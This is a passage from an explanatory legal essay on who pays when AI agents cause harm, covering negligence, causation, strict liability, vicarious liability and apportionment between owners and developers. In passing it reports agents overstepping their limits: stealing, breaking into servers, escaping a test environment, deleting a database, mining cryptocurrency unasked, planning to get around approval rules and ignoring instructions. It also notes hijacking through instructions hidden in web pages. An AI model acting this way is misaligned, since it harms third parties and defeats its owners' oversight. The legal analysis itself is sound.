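What an owner should have foreseen also depends on who the owner is. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot be expected to predict harmful AI behaviour, partly because systems that sound human lead them to expect human common sense. Developers could predict more of it through testing but currently have little incentive to test. Rane would base responsibility on what each party could know about the system's tendencies and how responsibly it acted on that knowledge.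 A hospital could fairly be expected to read its supplier's test results and reports of serious incidents. Alice had little information beyond a vague warning in the terms of use.

Foreseeability also changes with experience. Selbst describes how staff in the Duke hospital system gradually gained an intuitive understanding of an AI tool that detects sepsis. As this kind of knowledge spreads, courts can start to say which mistakes a careful user would catch, although secrecy about how AI systems fail may slow this. A court should judge each owner by what people knew at the time, so the first owner whose agent does something strange has a better defence than later owners whose agents do the same thing.

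Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, suggests a comparable limit for criminal law. In one scenario, a user sets a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it, perhaps by hiring people online who do not know that they are helping to commit a crime. Krook would make users strictly liable for "common knowledge risks". In a civil claim, such a rule would matter more to owners whose precautions failed than to owners who ignored a well-known risk, since the latter would usually be negligent anyway.

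### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

A claimant who can show that the harm was foreseeable still has to prove what the defendant did wrong. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes to make this easier by borrowing the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability. Under this doctrine, if a new kettle explodes on first use, a jury may infer that it was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part.

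Under the proposal, a negligence claim could go to the jury without further evidence of breach if a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional civil wrong, or if its behaviour clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance. The jury could still decide that the defendant had been careful.

The trading agent's theft and the break-in at Hugging Face would both be good candidates. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would help the victims of the theft, because tort law generally protects purely financial interests less than people's bodies, property and reputation.

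But Ramakrishnan proposes both changes to the law on developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run. The changes could apply to OpenAI when it runs agents on its own models, but as framed they would not apply to a hospital or a consumer running an agent.

If a model steals, that is some evidence that its developer trained or tested it badly. It is much weaker evidence against the agent's owner, who may have set strict limits that the agent got around. This is a good reason not to extend the inference automatically to owners. A court would need more evidence, such as proof that the agent used a permission the owner had no reason to grant. A bank that built its own agent on someone else's model is a closer case, because it chose the tools and was responsible for testing the finished system.

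### Proving causation

Causation is often easier to prove against an owner than against a developer. A claimant suing a developer may have to explain why the model behaved as it did in order to link the harm to a mistake in training. IMDA's group noted that experts can inspect ordinary code, but a trained model also depends on the quantity, variety and labelling of its data, and nobody can say exactly how much data is enough. Some members thought this made it almost impossible to identify what had gone wrong, and that the evidence would also be expensive to obtain. Others thought courts could manage, as they do with other technical disputes.

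A claimant suing an owner can often focus on whether a reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, without explaining what happened inside the model. If PocketOS had kept its key where the coding agent could not read it, the agent could not have used that key to delete the database. It is less certain that an approval step would have prevented the deletion, because the court has to decide whether the person asked would have refused. A better instruction is the hardest precaution for the claimant to rely on, since an agent that ignored one instruction might have ignored another.

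Tests could help in the uncertain cases. Let P₀ again be the probability of harm without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it. If the precaution never causes harm itself, the chance that it would have prevented a harm that did occur is roughly:

(P₀ − P₁) / P₀

Civil claimants normally have to show that their case is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone the precaution must more than halve the risk. In the earlier example of a firm whose agent might delete a client's records, requiring approval for every deletion reduced the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%. There is therefore a 75% chance that approval would have saved the records, which meets the standard of proof.

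Now suppose approval would have reduced the risk only to 1.2%. With $50,000 at stake, it would still save $400 a year in expected losses for $200 of staff time, so omitting it would be negligent. But the chance that it would have saved this client's records is only 40%, so the client would lose. A firm could therefore skip a worthwhile precaution for years without ever owing damages. Courts are wary of deciding individual cases on statistics alone, and a test will not exactly reproduce the original conditions, so other evidence could change the result in either direction.

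Owners may also argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland, whom Abungu discusses, think an AI system's unforeseeable actions often do this. The argument is weak when the owner's mistake was to give the agent too much freedom, because the missing precaution was meant to prevent misuse of that freedom. In California, AB 316 would probably bar at least the version that blames the agent's autonomy.

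### The agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. This can be useful evidence of causation. In Alice's case, it suggested that a stronger instruction would not have stopped the agent.

A model generates its written reasoning in the same way as any other text. The reasoning is not a direct record of the process that led to the action, and it may leave out important steps. Rane warns that a model's explanation of itself can be persuasive and still be unfaithful. IMDA's group cited research with different emphases, including the paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and work by the AI evaluator METR, which found that such reasoning may be highly informative even when it is not entirely faithful.

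If the agent quoted an instruction, that is good evidence that the agent received it. The agent's stated reason for disregarding the instruction is weaker evidence, and a court should compare it with the log of what the agent did. An expert could also rerun the task many times with stricter instructions and count how often the agent still broke in.

An AI agent's earlier written reasoning can count against its owner even if it doesn't reflect how the agent actually made its decisions. If last month's records contain plans for getting around an approval rule, an owner who read them had a warning. A business that kept such records might have to explain why nobody had read them.

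### When everyone took care

Sometimes harm occurs even though everyone took reasonable precautions. If that is true of Alice's case, the victims of identity theft have no negligence claim against anyone. Whether the loss should stay with them is a question of policy. IMDA's group suggested considering how clearly companies had disclosed known weaknesses, who benefited from the agent, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, and what insurance was available.

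People already suffer injuries that are nobody's fault, and as Selbst remarks, "we just call them accidents". On this view, negligence law fails only if harm from unpredicted AI behaviour becomes so common that society thinks the users of AI should be held responsible for it.

The number of people harmed without a negligence claim could rise even if agents make fewer mistakes than people. Suppose a firm's clerks make 100 mistakes a year that each harm one person, 80 of them through carelessness. The firm replaces the clerks with agents, which make 40 such mistakes, only five of them due to anyone's carelessness. Sixty fewer people are harmed each year, but the number with no negligence claim rises from 20 to 35. More careful owners would not help those 35 people, who could recover only under a rule that does not depend on fault, such as strict liability.

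## Should careful owners still pay?

Strict liability would help these victims, but it would make owners pay even when they had taken reasonable steps. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and users must consider whether negligence is adequate. The answer depends partly on how often people would run agents if they had to pay for the harm that care does not prevent.

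### Taking care and doing less

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how carefully people do something from how much they do it, since both affect how many accidents happen. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, and the risk grows with every mile. Under negligence, careful drivers do not pay for those accidents, so they may drive on a whim even if the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the harm they can expect to pay for.

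The same reasoning applies to agents. A hypothetical firm can run an agent on a task that brings in $4. Without a safety check, the run causes $9 of expected harm to strangers. A check costs $1 and reduces the expected harm to $5, so skipping it would be negligent.

| Firm's choice | Firm's average result under negligence | Firm's average result under strict liability | Result for everyone together |
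| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run without the check | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Run with the check | +$3 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Do not run | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under both negligence and strict liability, a firm that runs the agent does better with the check than without it. But a careful run earns the firm $3 and still causes $5 of expected harm. The firm would run the agent under negligence, because it pays none of that $5, but not under strict liability, because it would lose $2 on average. If the careful run earned $8 instead, the firm would run the agent under either rule, and under strict liability it would keep $3 on average.

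Shavell's proof is short. Let x be the level of care, y the number of runs, a(x, y) the owner's benefit after paying for care, and l(x) the expected harm per run. The total benefit to everyone is:

a(x, y) − y × l(x)

A strictly liable owner pays for the second term, so the owner's best choice is also the best choice overall. Under negligence, a careful owner considers only a(x, y) and so runs the agent too often.

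This problem could be worse with agents than with cars, because another run takes almost no time and little money. In principle, a court could find a firm negligent for running an agent on a task that was not worth the risk. But the court would have to know what each run was worth to the firm, which courts can rarely find out. Shavell showed that demanding more care than would otherwise be worthwhile could help, partly because it makes the activity less attractive. Another option is to combine negligence with a tax on the activity. A tax of $5 a run would stop the firm in the example, if someone could work out that $5 was the right amount.

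### What the result assumes

Shavell's model assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they treat a 1% chance of losing $100 like a certain loss of $1. It also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing, that courts can tell who took care, and that owners can pay. It adds up gains and losses without considering who bears them. Real owners may fear ruin, and a lawsuit over a missed gym class would cost far more than the class.

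Victims can often reduce the risk of harm from agents, although the simplest model assumes they cannot. For example, the gym's software supplier could have checked who was cancelling a booking. Shavell proved that when both sides' behaviour affects the risk, no liability rule based on care and harm can make both choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. Under negligence, owners run agents too often. Under strict liability with a defence if the victim was careless, potential victims do too much of whatever exposes them to harm.

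Which mistake is worse depends on whose activity is easier to reduce. A bank can run fewer agents, but a patient can hardly avoid having medical records. Herbosch adds that harm may also depend on others in the supply chain, such as the developer, so a rule for owners has to work alongside incentives for those companies.

The economic case for strict liability is weaker when the victims are the owner's customers and understand the risk. Such customers can treat the expected harm as part of the price and buy less. The strangers whose data Alice's agent exposed could not limit their risk this way.

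### The employer and the employee

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) argues that the people behind an agent should be strictly liable under *respondeat superior*, the American term for an employer's vicarious liability. One reason for that doctrine, according to *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), is that an employer can select, train and monitor its workers, and can usually bear or insure the loss more easily than they can. Another is that victims should be compensated even when the worker has no money, and an AI agent never has any.

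Strict liability would also reduce the unfair advantage of replacing people with software. In the earlier example, a firm's clerks made 80 careless mistakes a year, while its agents made 40, only five of them through anyone's carelessness. The firm would be vicariously liable for all 80 of the clerks' mistakes, but under negligence it would pay for at most five of the agents'. Under strict liability, it would pay for all 40. It would still save money by switching to agents, but the saving would be closer to the real improvement in safety.

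The analogy with employers is imperfect because an agent cannot commit a legal wrong, and Herbosch considers discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents misplaced. A legislature could still use the analogy in two ways. It could make owners pay whenever an agent causes harm. That would be stricter than the rule for employers, who do not pay for accidents that a careful employee could not have avoided. Or it could make owners pay only when the agent does something that would be a wrong if a person did it.

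The second option is closer to the law on employees, and it would easily cover theft or a break-in. It is harder to apply when an agent does something no person could do, because a court would have no human to compare it with. For example, an agent might rank thousands of job applicants by patterns that a recruiter would never notice.

English law also has "non-delegable" duties, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement discusses in more detail than its draft, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A hospital, for instance, is responsible to a patient if its contractor is careless, even if it hired a competent one. Such a duty might help a patient whose treatment an agent mishandled, if a court were willing to assess the treatment itself rather than look for a careless person. It would not help a stranger whose server the agent broke into.

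### When an agent is off duty

Courts hold employers liable for harm their employees cause in the course of employment, but not for harm an employee causes while "on a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in 1834. Lior argues that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in", because people create them to carry out certain tasks and they remain tools for those tasks even when they behave in ways nobody wanted.

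Ignoring an instruction would probably not take an agent outside the scope of its work. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus. His employer had forbidden this but was still liable, because he did it in the course of driving the bus. Alice's agent likewise broke her rule about asking permission while trying to book her class. Under this approach, an owner could not avoid liability just by adding "do nothing illegal" to every prompt.

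Lior's claim is less convincing when the agent does something unrelated to its task. IMDA's group cited an agent that started diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If an employee did that for private gain, it could well count as a frolic, for which the employer generally isn't liable. But the usual reason for excusing the employer is weaker when applied to an agent's owner, because the victim can sue an employee but not an agent.

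An American court took a broader view of employment in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves on a dry dock and flooded part of it. He was not trying to do his job, but the court held the government liable because damage by returning sailors was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship and its crew there. By the same reasoning, an owner could be liable for mining that an agent did without being asked if this was a known risk of giving agents access to powerful computers.

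Owners have a better excuse if someone else takes control of the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The agent is then more like a stolen van. But the owner could still be negligent for leaving the agent open to a well-known attack.

### Animals, children and cars

English law makes the keeper of a tiger strictly liable for the harm it does. A dog's keeper is strictly liable in fewer circumstances, and only if the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. Many American states make owners pay for any dog bite, while others require the owner to have known, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous.

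A rule based on known tendencies would be stricter for agents than it sounds, because a break-in by one agent may reveal something about every agent running on the same model, while a bite reveals something about only one dog. Dogs are also easier to control. A lead prevents most of the harm a dog could do, but an agent's owner has to guess which websites it might visit. The law on dogs also offers little help in deciding what a developer should pay, because dogs have no equivalent of a company that trains a model and sells it to thousands of households.

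Parental liability is a more lenient model in common-law countries, where parents are generally liable for a child's wrongs only if they were careless in supervising the child. Some American states add limited liability by statute. German law presumes that parents failed to supervise properly unless they prove otherwise, and French law makes them strictly liable. Because these rules vary, the comparison cannot settle which one is best for agents. Parents also differ from an owner such as a bank, which uses its agent for profit and can switch it off.

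The keeper of a car is a better comparison for a business, because both expose others to a risk for their own benefit and cannot remove it by being careful. The European Parliament also used this model in 2020. But liability for cars also varies by country. German keepers are strictly liable up to a cap, except in cases of force majeure or when someone takes the car without permission through no fault of the keeper. English law relies on negligence and compulsory insurance.

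Cars mostly cause injuries and physical damage near the road, and insurers can estimate the cost from decades of claims. An AI agent can cause purely financial losses to people in several countries at once. The case for keeper liability still stands, but lawmakers could not simply copy the limits from a traffic statute.

### The burst reservoir

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The court held that a landowner who brings something dangerous and unusual onto the land can be liable if it escapes and causes damage, even if the landowner was not negligent. Singapore's courts have applied the rule to "hot works", such as welding. Some members of IMDA's group found such an escape a useful analogy for agents that behave unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to call agents dangerous.

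The analogy works best for OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test environment. Alice's agent did not escape, because she sent it onto the internet to book a class. English courts also limit *Rylands* to harm to land and do not apply it to personal injury, so the rule would need a great deal of adaptation to cover AI agents.

American courts apply a related rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts that the activity should be dangerous but objects that courts also require it to be uncommon. Under that requirement, as more people used agents, the total harm would probably grow, but agents would become less likely to qualify for strict liability. The requirement of danger is a stronger reason for excluding many agents, since one that can only read a calendar poses little danger.

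### The case for paying without fault

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what the owner did wrong. If a hospital's agent corrupted a patient's record, the patient would not need an expert to describe a better approval system. Members of IMDA's group also thought that clearer liability could give users more confidence and encourage companies to build agents with narrower purposes and better safeguards.

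A negligence rule can also discourage owners from looking for problems. If a firm tests its agent, finds that it sometimes ignores instructions, and uses it anyway, the test results may be the best evidence against the firm. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, argues that no-fault liability avoids this because the firm would pay whether or not it knew about the risk. This is a good argument while standards of care are unclear. But a court can also treat a failure to test as negligent, and a strictly liable owner would still have a reason not to keep logs that prove its agent did the damage.

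The post's proposal goes further and would have both criminal and civil law treat an AI's actions as those of whoever deployed it. Another commenter replied that people should pay for the stitches if their dog bites someone, but that the law should not treat them as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. The commenter is right about careful owners, because Shavell's argument is for making people take the cost of harm into account, which does not require convicting them of a crime.

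*Just Strict Liability* argues on moral grounds that the wrong lies in delegating work that affects other people to inanimate things that are insensitive to care. This would explain why an owner might owe a victim something even after choosing and supervising the agent well. The argument is more persuasive when a hospital replaces a nurse's judgment with an agent than when someone uses an agent to fill in a booking form.

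### Three objections

Careful owners have fewer accidents, so they can expect to pay less under strict liability, even though it treats careful and careless owners the same after an accident, as some members of IMDA's group objected. In the example above, the $1 check saves a strictly liable firm $4 in expected payments, so the firm has a good reason to use it. The objection would be stronger if insurers charged every owner the same premium, because a careful firm would then pay for the check without lowering its premium.

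Strict liability could also deter useful deployment. Shavell's model of accidents between strangers includes the benefit to the injurer but not benefits to others. Herbosch lists such external benefits among the features that may justify adjusting the law for AI. Suppose each run of an agent earns a hospital $3, is worth another $4 to patients who do not pay for it, and causes $5 of expected harm. The total benefit of $7 exceeds the harm, but a strictly liable hospital would expect to lose $2 per run and would stop using the agent. Early deployments may also help developers make later agents safer, which benefits future users more than the first owners. These are good reasons to be cautious about strict liability in medicine, but they matter less for a trading agent, whose owner keeps most of the benefit.

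Other members worried about open-ended liability. Harm from an agent may spread more widely and unpredictably than a flood from a reservoir, and firms might stay out of some markets rather than accept that risk. But any loss the owner avoids falls on strangers, who usually know even less about the agent. The law could also limit strict liability to foreseeable types of harm, so an owner would not pay for every remote consequence.

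*Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against treating every AI system like dynamite or a lion, with strict liability for any harm it causes. Abraham and Sharkey likewise argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses and harms need different rules. A single rule for everything an agent might do would be simpler, but it would be either too harsh on Alice or too lenient on a bank.

### Caps, high-risk uses and reversed burdens

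A cap makes the owner's risk easier to predict, but it weakens the incentive that justified strict liability. Suppose the $5 of expected harm from a careful run comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss. If the law caps damages at $2,000, the owner's expected payment falls to $2. The firm that earns $3 a run would then run its agent again, and the victim of an accident would bear $3,000 of the loss.

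Lawmakers could apply the cap only to owners who took care. This would give careful owners some protection without limiting what careless owners owe. German law does something similar for cars, where victims can claim more than the cap if they prove fault.

IMDA's group also considered limiting liability to victims within one or two "hops" of the defendant in the chain of events. In Alice's case, the cloud company might be one hop away and the people who suffered identity theft two hops away. Under a one-hop limit, the company would then be compensated even though it could have improved its security, while the people who could do almost nothing to protect themselves would be excluded.

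Restricting strict liability to high-risk uses would be better if lawmakers defined those uses by what an agent can access. A rule based only on sector would cover a harmless scheduling tool in a hospital and miss Alice's agent. Even a rule based on access would be harsh on consumers, who often cannot choose what a finished product can do.

If owners had to prove that they took reasonable steps, as the European Parliament proposed for systems that were not high-risk, they would have a reason to keep good records. But a careful owner who proved this would still pay nothing, so the $3 run with $5 of expected harm would go ahead. Reversing the burden of proof therefore solves the problem of evidence but doesn't prevent excessive use. It suits businesses that can keep records, but would be much less fair to Alice.

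Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes no-fault compensation for harm caused by some kinds of AI, modelled on workers' compensation. An administrative body would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and victims could no longer sue under state tort law for harms the scheme covered. This would be faster than a negligence trial, but a schedule works best for injuries that resemble one another. Logue would rely on existing tort and fiduciary principles for financial and legal AI, where a developer or adviser may be best placed to prevent negligent advice.

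### Leaving the remaining loss with the manufacturer

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose in *Liability for robots II* that careful owners should not pay. A careless operator would pay for the harm, and a careless victim would bear it if the operator had been careful. If both had taken care, the manufacturer would pay, even if the robot had no defect.

Their model represents the expected loss as:

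(w × z / r) × p × L

Here w is how much the operator uses the robot, z is how much the victim does things that expose them to it, and r is the manufacturer's investment in safety. The probability p depends on how carefully the operator and victim behave, and L is the loss if an accident happens. Doubling the investment in safety halves the expected loss, other things being equal.

Under this rule, operators and victims take proper care to avoid liability, and the manufacturer invests in safety to reduce what it pays for the accidents that still happen. Guerra and colleagues argue that courts would struggle to judge whether a manufacturer had done enough research, so it is better to make the manufacturer pay for those accidents and let it decide how much research to do. The manufacturer would also have a reason to design its products to keep records that could prove an operator's negligence.

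Careful operators would pay nothing for accidents, so they would still use robots too much. The manufacturer could correct this by charging a fee for each use equal to its expected liability, which is (z / r) × p × L in the model. In the earlier example, the fee would be $5, so the firm earning $3 a run would stop. Careful owners would therefore pay through the price of the agent. The researchers prefer this to leaving the remaining loss with operators, because a manufacturer can pass the cost to its customers more easily than customers can influence its research.

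Many AI companies already charge by usage, so the fee is more realistic for agents than for most machines. Setting the amount would be harder, because a developer may not know whether a customer is using its model to write birthday messages or to edit medical records. An average fee would be too high for the birthday messages and too low for the medical records.

The model leaves out fully autonomous robots, whose operators have no control. It still covers an operator who only does maintenance or responds to warnings, so it could apply to most owners who set an agent's task and permissions. It also treats the manufacturer as a single company, although the developer and the system provider are often separate. The fee would be especially hard to collect for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it on a private computer without paying the developer per run. If such an owner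 were careful, neither the price nor the liability rule would discourage a run that did more harm than good.

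## How is responsibility divided between owner and developer?

When an owner is careless with an agent that its developer built badly, a court has to divide the loss between them, which lawyers call apportionment. American courts usually compare how much each party was at fault. Most proposals for AI agents instead start from how much control each party had, on the reasoning that people should be held responsible only for what they could have changed.

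### What each party can change and know

The owner controls the agent's task, permissions and supervision, and the developer controls the model. Each also knows things the other may not. The owner knows whose data the agent can reach and what has gone wrong in that job before, while the developer has test results and reports from many customers. The system provider can add an approval step for every customer at once, and may be able to see what the agent did if the agent runs on the provider's servers.

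*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that owners may be badly placed to spot a defect in an agent and may be unable to fix one they find. This supports holding the provider liable under the "least-cost avoider" theory, which assigns a loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. But providers cannot anticipate everything owners will do with an agent. American law already makes people liable for hiring a worker without reasonable checks (negligent selection) or failing to monitor one (negligent supervision), and Gabison and Xian would apply both ideas to owners. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials would need more supervision than one that books a holiday.

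The least-cost theory works badly when two parties could each have taken a cheap precaution. PocketOS could have kept its key away from the coding agent, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. If the law always made only the company with the cheaper precaution pay, the other would have little reason to fix its own mistake.

Herbosch would first ask who suffered the harm. Someone who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer has chosen to rely on it, and can limit the damage by checking its work. If the tool gives bad advice, the developer may have to pay, but less if the user was careless. A cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car did not choose to rely on AI, and neither did a patient whose doctor used it without saying so. They should be able to claim against both the developer and the owner.

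The owner's share of responsibility should grow with what the owner knew about the agent's limits. Herbosch rejects strict liability for owners as too inflexible, though a fully informed owner of a simple system might face something close to it. Developers would have a good reason to tell owners about problems, since doing so would shift some of the responsibility to the owners.

Developers would also have a reason to give owners too many warnings. A court should therefore count only information the owner could act on. For example, a hospital that knows its agent confuses patients with the same name can make it check dates of birth. The vague warning that Alice received about her booking agent would not count.

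### Did the owner choose the means?

Information does not settle what should happen when an owner asks for something harmless and the agent finds a harmful way to do it. Yao proposes an "interaction-based" framework for such cases. A court would look at the particular step that caused the harm and use the agent's log to answer four questions:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
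3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions?
4. Was it a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affected a third party, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

The answers put the step into one of three categories, the second of which has two types.

| Category | Example | Closest existing law | Who would pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use, where a person controls each step | A text editor | Product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
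| Joint planning, where the AI follows a person's instructions | The agent that agreed to a Davos sponsorship | Hiring an independent contractor | Mainly the companies behind the agent, unless the owner knowingly gave it broad authority |
| Joint planning, where a person follows the AI's advice | Lawyers who cited invented cases | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The lawyers or the developer, depending on what the interface disclosed |
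| Autonomous drift, where the AI abandons the person's goal | A companion chatbot that starts encouraging self-harm | An employee's "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

A client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao compares such a client to Sebastian Heyneman, who wanted a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and never chose to buy a sponsorship. But an agent cannot pay as a contractor can, so responsibility would pass to the developer, tool provider or system provider if they had let the agent make large commitments without spending limits or approval.

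The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and defended the brief after the court questioned the cases. The developer might share liability if the interface had presented the citations as real and hidden any uncertainty, but the lawyers would be mainly responsible if it had displayed a warning to check them.

One incident can fall into several categories. The coding agent's owner let it blog about its work, which was joint planning, but the agent drifted when it wrote its attack on the software maintainer. The owner's share of liability would depend on how much freedom the owner knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. The companies behind the agent might still bear most of the liability if they let it publish such claims without review.

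Andrew's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. It did this to pursue the goal he had set, so it had not drifted from that goal, but the removal affected a third party and Andrew had not confirmed it. Most of the responsibility would probably fall on whoever built an agent that could do this without asking.

A serious weakness of the comparison with contractors is that it can reward owners for being vague. An owner who sets a goal and stops paying attention resembles a contractor's client, while one who gives careful instructions about method is more like an employer. Yao would reduce this problem by blaming owners who knowingly grant excessive authority, but that would still excuse owners who never considered how much authority they were granting. Liability for negligent selection and supervision would cover some of those owners.

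The treatment of drift is also too generous. Yao thinks a frolic frees the owner completely, whereas Lior would still hold the owner liable. If a firm's agent started mining cryptocurrency, the firm would pay nothing under Yao's view and for the whole loss under Lior's. A better test would be whether the firm gave the agent access it did not need. Also, in three of the four incidents the loss fell mainly on the person using the AI, so only the attack on the maintainer tests how the framework applies to outsiders.

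### Less control, less liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, suggests a simpler method based on British law for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge of an approved car from criminal liability for how it drives itself. Under an earlier Act, an insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from the company responsible.

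The brief sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what they can access. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and its user is mainly liable. At level 5, an agent acts almost independently in an open environment, and more of the liability moves to the developer, meaning everyone who helped build the agent. Interface would often hold these companies jointly responsible, so that a victim does not have to work out which one made the mistake.

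The brief is less clear about the middle levels. According to its summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but according to its main text, users remain in charge until level 4. This discrepancy could affect many owners, because Interface expects agents that need approval for payments to fall around these levels.

A self-driving car also needs approval before it can drive on British roads. AI agents have no equivalent approval process, so Interface gives their users more responsibility for choosing a suitable one. It warns that if having less control always made users less liable, people might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents and expect developers to pay for any harm.

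This is a bigger problem for agents than for cars because owners can often change an agent's level of autonomy themselves. A business that lets its HubSpot Breeze agents run without approval, for example, gives up control and makes harm more likely, so its liability should not fall. A court should ask how much control the owner could reasonably have kept, not how much it had when the harm occurred. The business would then remain responsible, while a consumer whose agent had no approval setting would have a much better defence.

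### Weighing each contribution

A single autonomy level would not capture how differently two owners of the same agent can behave. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes mapping each case as an Operational Agency Graph. Points represent people, companies and AI agents, and arrows between them represent instructions, design choices and other influences. Each arrow has a description and a weight of heavy, moderate or light.

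The division of responsibility depends on three kinds of evidence. The first is the goal someone gave the AI or built into it, which is used in place of intent. The second is whether the system's predictions or records indicated the danger, which helps show what its makers or users should have foreseen. The third is the quality of its safeguards, which is evidence of care. In this framework, an AI agent is never liable itself, so the court traces liability back to a person or company.

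In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The developer bears heavy responsibility because it had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, CreatorBot's logs contained warnings of copyright infringement, and its list of blocked sites was easy to get around. The user bears little responsibility if the request was innocent and the user didn't know about the other agents, but heavy responsibility if the user told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

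The graph is also useful when an owner chooses a bad tool. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, rental applicants alleged that a tenant-screening score discriminated against Black and Hispanic people. The score was not an agent in the sense used here, but the court let claims proceed against both a landlord and the company that supplied the score. Mukherjee and Chang would give the landlord a separate arrow for selecting and using the tool, so the supplier's mistake would not excuse the landlord's.

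However, the weights don't determine each party's share of the loss. Two heavy arrows could mean a 50/50 split or an 80/20 split. The researchers would allow a numerical scale, but they don't explain how to convert its scores into percentages. The CreatorBot example is also unusually easy because it assumes that the claimant has obtained damning documents from the developer. A court could best use the graph as a checklist to avoid overlooking anyone, and the jury would still have to choose the percentages.

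### Splitting $100,000

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case with a $100,000 loss. A restaurant and an electronics shop share a web server. The restaurant's owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and the system deletes the shop's records to free up space. The shop had ignored two emails recommending backups, and the developer could easily have made the system ask before deleting files.

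Suppose a jury finds the restaurant 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the shop 10%. Comparative fault reduces the shop's compensation by 10%, so it can recover $90,000. A few American states still apply contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

Under proportionate liability, the restaurant owes $60,000 of the $90,000 and the developer owes $30,000, and neither has to cover the other's share. Under joint and several liability, the shop can collect the full $90,000 from either of them. If the developer pays it all, it can claim $60,000 back from the restaurant, which is called contribution. The choice of rule makes little difference to the shop if both can pay.

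| Rule | Shop receives if both can pay | If the restaurant cannot pay | If the developer cannot pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionate liability | $90,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Proportionate liability with unpaid shares redistributed | $90,000 | $75,000 | About $85,700 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a party at least 51% at fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

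Redistribution spreads an unpaid share among everyone else who was at fault, including the victim. If the restaurant is bankrupt, only the developer's 30% and the shop's 10% remain, so the developer bears three-quarters of the whole loss and the shop one-quarter. A California court used this method in *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), dividing an unpaid share two to one between a driver who was 20% at fault and a defendant who was 10% at fault.

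Under joint and several liability, the remaining defendant has to cover the share of one that is bankrupt, which can be very hard on an owner. If the restaurant had been only 1% at fault and the developer had no money, the restaurant could have had to pay for everything except the shop's own share. Under proportionate liability, the shop would bear the developer's unpaid share instead, though it may have been even less at fault than the restaurant.

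Lawmakers have not settled on one approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, but an owner who only uses an agent is usually not one of them. Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only for certain claims under the state's anti-discrimination law.

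### Contracts and indemnities

The restaurant and the developer can agree to divide responsibility differently between themselves, usually through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's losses. If the restaurant had promised to indemnify the developer against claims over the restaurant's use of the system, the developer could pay the shop $90,000 and try to recover all of it from the restaurant, rather than $60,000. But courts often require clear contract language before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence.

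The shop never signed that contract, so it can still sue the developer. If the restaurant is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer bears the loss. Similarly, a liability cap in the developer's terms limits what it owes its customers but does not reduce what it owes the shop. If the cap is a year's fees of $1,200, the restaurant might recover only that amount from the developer after paying the shop, instead of $30,000.

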